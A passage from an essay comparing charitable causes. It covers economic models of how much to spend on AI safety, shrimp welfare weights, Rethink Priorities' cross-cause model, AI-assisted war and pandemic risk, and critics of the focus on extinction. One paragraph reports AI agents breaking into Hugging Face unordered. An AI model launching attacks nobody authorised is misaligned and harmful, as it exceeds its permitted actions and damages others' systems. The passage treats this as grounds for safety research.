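- The rest of an average person's life, valued from today, will be worth about 120 times a year's consumption.

Eliminating the removable half a percent is therefore worth 0.005 × 120, or 0.6 years of GDP. Jones shows that it makes sense to spend something if, approximately,

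effectiveness × years of spending × willingness to pay > 1

With his main inputs this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The full solution is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Main inputs | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | 0 |
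| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The average was 8.1 percent of GDP, and about two-thirds of the runs gave at least 1 percent. A third gave zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In an article by Gilson (2026), Jones says the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

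With Jones's other inputs unchanged, his formula gives zero spending when the risk over the decade is below about 0.24 percent. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent by 2100 is about 0.05 percent a decade if spread evenly, so someone who trusts that figure should spend nothing. The experts' 3 percent is about 0.4 percent a decade, which would justify spending roughly 5 percent of GDP. If Thorstad is right that the usual arguments don't establish that AI will seek power on a catastrophic scale, that is a reason to use a lower figure.

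Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach similar conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They calculate that even if the risk is only around 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid it, and they conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But the 10 percent figure assumes that the risk is removed completely, so research that only lowers it is worth less.

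Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a more general argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* As Jones describes it, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large amounts to reduce existential risk without counting future generations. For example, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that all 340 million Americans die saves 340 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, this is worth $3.4 billion, so a project that achieves it for less passes the cost-benefit test.

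These are good reasons to spend more on AI safety than we do now, but they don't show that it is worth more than every other cause. In Jones's main model, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. In expectation, that saves 20 million of the world's 8 billion people at about $1.5 million each, nearly 400 times what it costs to save a life with bednets. A government should therefore fund the safety work if it would otherwise leave the money for its citizens to spend on themselves, but a donor who could buy bednets should do that instead, unless safety work is far more effective than Jones assumes.

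The interests of people alive today also support making AI safer more clearly than they support stopping it. In slides on whether to develop AI at all, Jones (2025) finds that people with little aversion to risk should accept up to a 33 percent chance that AI kills everyone in exchange for much faster economic growth. For more risk-averse people, the limit falls to 2 percent or less, because people who already live comfortably gain little from buying more. Their limit rises to about 25 percent if AI would also halve death rates. Bostrom's 2026 paper reaches similarly high figures, also because AI could lower death rates.

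### Farm animals

People kill tens of billions of farm animals every year, and many live in painful conditions that companies could improve cheaply. For example, campaigners persuade food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Few donors fund this work, so it may be among the most effective uses of money for anyone who thinks animal suffering matters a great deal.

It is extremely hard to estimate how much a shrimp's welfare matters compared with a human's. Rethink Priorities (2026), a research organisation, offers donors a quiz in which the lowest option above zero counts a shrimp's welfare as 0.1 percent of a human's. In the online discussion of the quiz, Vasco Grilo argued that a reasonable person could instead go by the number of neurons, which would make a shrimp's welfare count about a millionth as much as a human's.

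Suppose $1,000 spares 100,000 shrimps a year of suffering each. If shrimp suffering counts 0.1 percent as much as human suffering, this is as good as preventing 100 years of human suffering. If it counts a millionth as much, this is as good as preventing about five weeks. The same $1,000 spent on bednets adds about 15 years of human life. If adding a year of human life counts as much as preventing a year of human suffering, the shrimp project is clearly better than bednets at the first weight and clearly worse at the second.

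An advocate of AI safety can also argue that advanced AI may soon transform farming, which would make today's reforms matter much less. If AI locked in people's present attitudes, factory farming could continue for a very long time, so someone who cares about animals has a reason to influence AI too. But they would need to work on which values shape AI, because ordinary safety research could succeed completely and leave the animals no better off.

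### Rethink Priorities' models

Some researchers have tried to compare all these causes on one scale. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, an early attempt, lets users enter a range for each uncertain quantity. It then draws many random values from those ranges to show how users' choices of range affect a comparison of global health, animal welfare and existential risk.

In May 2026 the organisation launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among eight other funds. These cover global health, farm animals, nuclear weapons, biosecurity and AI safety. The model estimates what each fund achieves, then scores the fund under 14 *worldviews*, which are sets of assumptions about matters such as animals, the distant future and risk. It allocates an imaginary $200 million in steps of $2 million, and each fund becomes less attractive as it receives more money.

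In the discussion of the launch, Chris Leong objected that giving 46 percent to animal welfare seemed too much when AI was progressing so quickly. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, replied that the model already reduced the value of everything except AI safety by 40 percent, to allow for an AI catastrophe or for changes that made other work pointless. He chose that figure after informally asking several people. Raising it to 90 percent gave AI safety little extra money and lowered the total for all catastrophic risks, probably because the reduction also applied to work on nuclear weapons and biosecurity.

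In this model, greater confidence that AI will soon transform the world hardly changes how much is allocated to AI safety. One reason is that some worldviews disfavour long shots, and a very cautious one may disfavour AI projects that could backfire. Another is the weight given to the distant future. Worldviews with 30 percent of the total weight place no value on anything more than 100 years away, while the estimates for later centuries assume that today's high level of risk will pass. Someone who gave the distant future full weight and didn't mind long shots would get a very different answer.

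The 46 percent figure is weak evidence that animals should come first. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns that small changes in how researchers divide extinction risk among AI, biology and nuclear weapons can change where a lot of money goes. The model doesn't cover climate change. Rethink Priorities also discloses that it has received grants from several of the organisations whose funds it recommends. Nick Laing, a commenter, worried that too many of its researchers came from animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Davis answered that Laing had misidentified the main contributors, and asked critics to say which inputs were wrong.

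The organisation has since replaced the single AI reduction with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above one. This is an improvement, because AI could make some work more effective. Cheap automatic monitoring of farms, for instance, would make it easier to enforce welfare rules.

### When one project helps two causes

A virus that a terrorist designs with the help of AI is both an AI risk and a pandemic risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent and the chance of a pandemic catastrophe is 3 percent, but 2 of those 3 points come from diseases that AI helped to design, and the AI figure also includes those 2 points. Adding the two figures gives 13 percent, but the true total is 11. A programme that prevented half of the AI-designed diseases would remove one percentage point of risk. It is fair to credit that point to both causes, but anyone adding up the benefits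 should count it only once.

AI may also make war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways a race between the United States and China could do this. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country falling behind might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily measure how capable a rival's AI is, so both sides might expect to win. A government might also attack early because it feared a rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines.

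Some experts doubt that AI could ever make a nuclear deterrent useless, because the other side would develop countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI could help keep the peace by monitoring arms control agreements or reducing the misunderstandings that lead to war. These are mostly arguments about what could happen, and they don't show how much AI has changed the risk of war so far.

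The evidence about cyberattacks is more direct. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had ordered the attack. Research that makes agents less likely to launch attacks nobody ordered therefore improves computer security now and may reduce the risk of losing control of AI later.

Other projects have the same double benefit. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions would help prevent both accidental war and AI disasters. Filters that stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons serve both biosecurity and AI safety. In the discussion of the Rethink Priorities fund, Davis suggested that widely available protective equipment might keep its value in an AI-driven future better than most work, because some of the worst AI scenarios involve a disease. A donor who can't decide between AI and pandemics could start with projects like these.

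AI safety overlaps only partly with other causes. Research on whether a model hides its intentions would do little to stop a border war, and cleaner air wouldn't prevent an AI-assisted coup.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some AI researchers think the attention to extinction is itself harmful. In a *Noema* magazine article published after the 2023 statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that governments can pass only a limited number of laws each year, and that people take cues from one another about what to worry about. If extinction becomes a global priority, they expect surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and AI's effects on workers to get less attention. They compare rogue AI to an asteroid strike, which is possible but so unlikely that society rightly spends little on it.

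Richards and colleagues also argue that the two aims can conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might help contain a dangerous system, but it could also make models harder for outsiders to examine and help a few companies dominate. Lazar and colleagues suspect that rules aimed at future rogue systems benefit AI companies by entrenching their power. They would rather build institutions that deal with present harms and can handle new ones later. They ask why anyone should trust society to control future AI if it won't do the hard work of controlling today's.

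The philosopher Huw Price replies that people can care about both short-term and long-term risks. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recommends addressing them together, partly because they are connected. Richards and colleagues partly agree. They support research on giving AI a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulation, which would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives.

Neither group of critics measures whether concern about extinction displaces other work. A good test would compare funding, laws or news coverage on present harms with what they would have been if extinction had received less attention. If displacement does occur, the loss to other work should be subtracted from the benefits of AI safety campaigns. A campaign that took a million dollars away from work on surveillance, for example, would have to do at least as much good as that money would have done there.

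The evidence has changed since the critics wrote in 2023. Lazar and colleagues based part of their case on the view, which they attributed to most of the statement's signatories, that runaway AI was some way off and would need a major scientific advance. That view is harder to hold now that some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027. Richards and colleagues relied more on physical constraints, arguing that AI would need people to run its mines, power plants and chip factories, and that people would have many chances to intervene before machines could do all of this. AI's recent successes have mostly been in software and mathematics, so they do little to weaken that argument.

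In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined why people disagree about AI risk. They used several language models to break down what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast into 1,943 conclusions and the reasons for them, then compared optimists with pessimists. On extinction, the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. Differences in values and definitions mattered more in arguments about whether AI companions are good for people.

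The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. If their disagreement is typical, better evidence about AI should gradually narrow the dispute, at least among people who haven't yet taken a side.

The podcast's guests are not a representative sample and may have reasons they don't give in public. The study's subject is also narrower than the choice between causes. Two people who agree completely about the risk from AI could still disagree about whether to help hens, villagers or future generations, and no discovery about AI would settle their disagreement.

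The podcast offers a little evidence about whether discussing extinction displaces other subjects. Guests reached 209 conclusions about extinction, 120 about jobs and 98 about relationships. They still discussed both of the other subjects, though they might have spent more time on them if extinction hadn't come up.

### Dividing money and careers

A large funder should rarely give everything to one cause, because the best projects run out. Suppose the first million dollars for AI safety does 10 units of good, and each further million does a tenth less than the one before. Biosecurity starts at 6 units and declines at the same rate. The funder should give the first five million to AI safety and the sixth to biosecurity, then give each further million to whichever cause it would help more. Someone giving $1,000 barely changes how much good the next dollar does in either cause, so diminishing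 returns are no reason for her to split it.

Moral uncertainty can be a reason to split even a small donation, but people disagree about how. For example, a donor might think it 60 percent likely that only humans matter. If so, her donation would do 10 units of good in AI safety and none in animal welfare. If animals matter too, it would do 10 and 40 units respectively. Animal welfare has the higher expected value, 16 units against 10, so one approach is to give it everything, even though she thinks this will probably achieve nothing. Another is to divide the money in proportion to how likely she thinks each view is, which gives 60 percent to AI safety and 40 percent to animal welfare. Rethink Priorities uses six such methods and takes a weighted average of the results, because none of them has general support.

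Funders and advisers differ in how they prioritise AI. 80,000 Hours puts it first. Rethink Priorities spreads its donors' money across causes, and distributed more than $700,000 in its first round, according to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*. Coefficient Giving, which pays for a good deal of AI safety research, also has funds for reducing lead poisoning and for economic growth. These organisations are partly answering different questions. An adviser can rank AI first for the next talented graduate, while a foundation with billions of dollars has to fund many things before an extra dollar does about as much good in one as in another.

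Specialist AI safety funds are still tiny compared with the minimum of $310 billion a year that Jones recommends. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations. The gap is a strong reason for governments to spend more, but the field is too small to use anything like the recommended amount quickly.

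People choosing careers also have to consider *personal fit*, meaning how good they would be at a particular job, because skills can't move between causes as quickly as money can. Suppose an average worker does twice as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity. A virologist who would be average at AI safety but five times as productive as the average worker in biosecurity would do two and a half times as much good in biosecurity, so she should stay there. A programmer with no background in biology should probably choose AI safety, even if the two of them agree about every risk.
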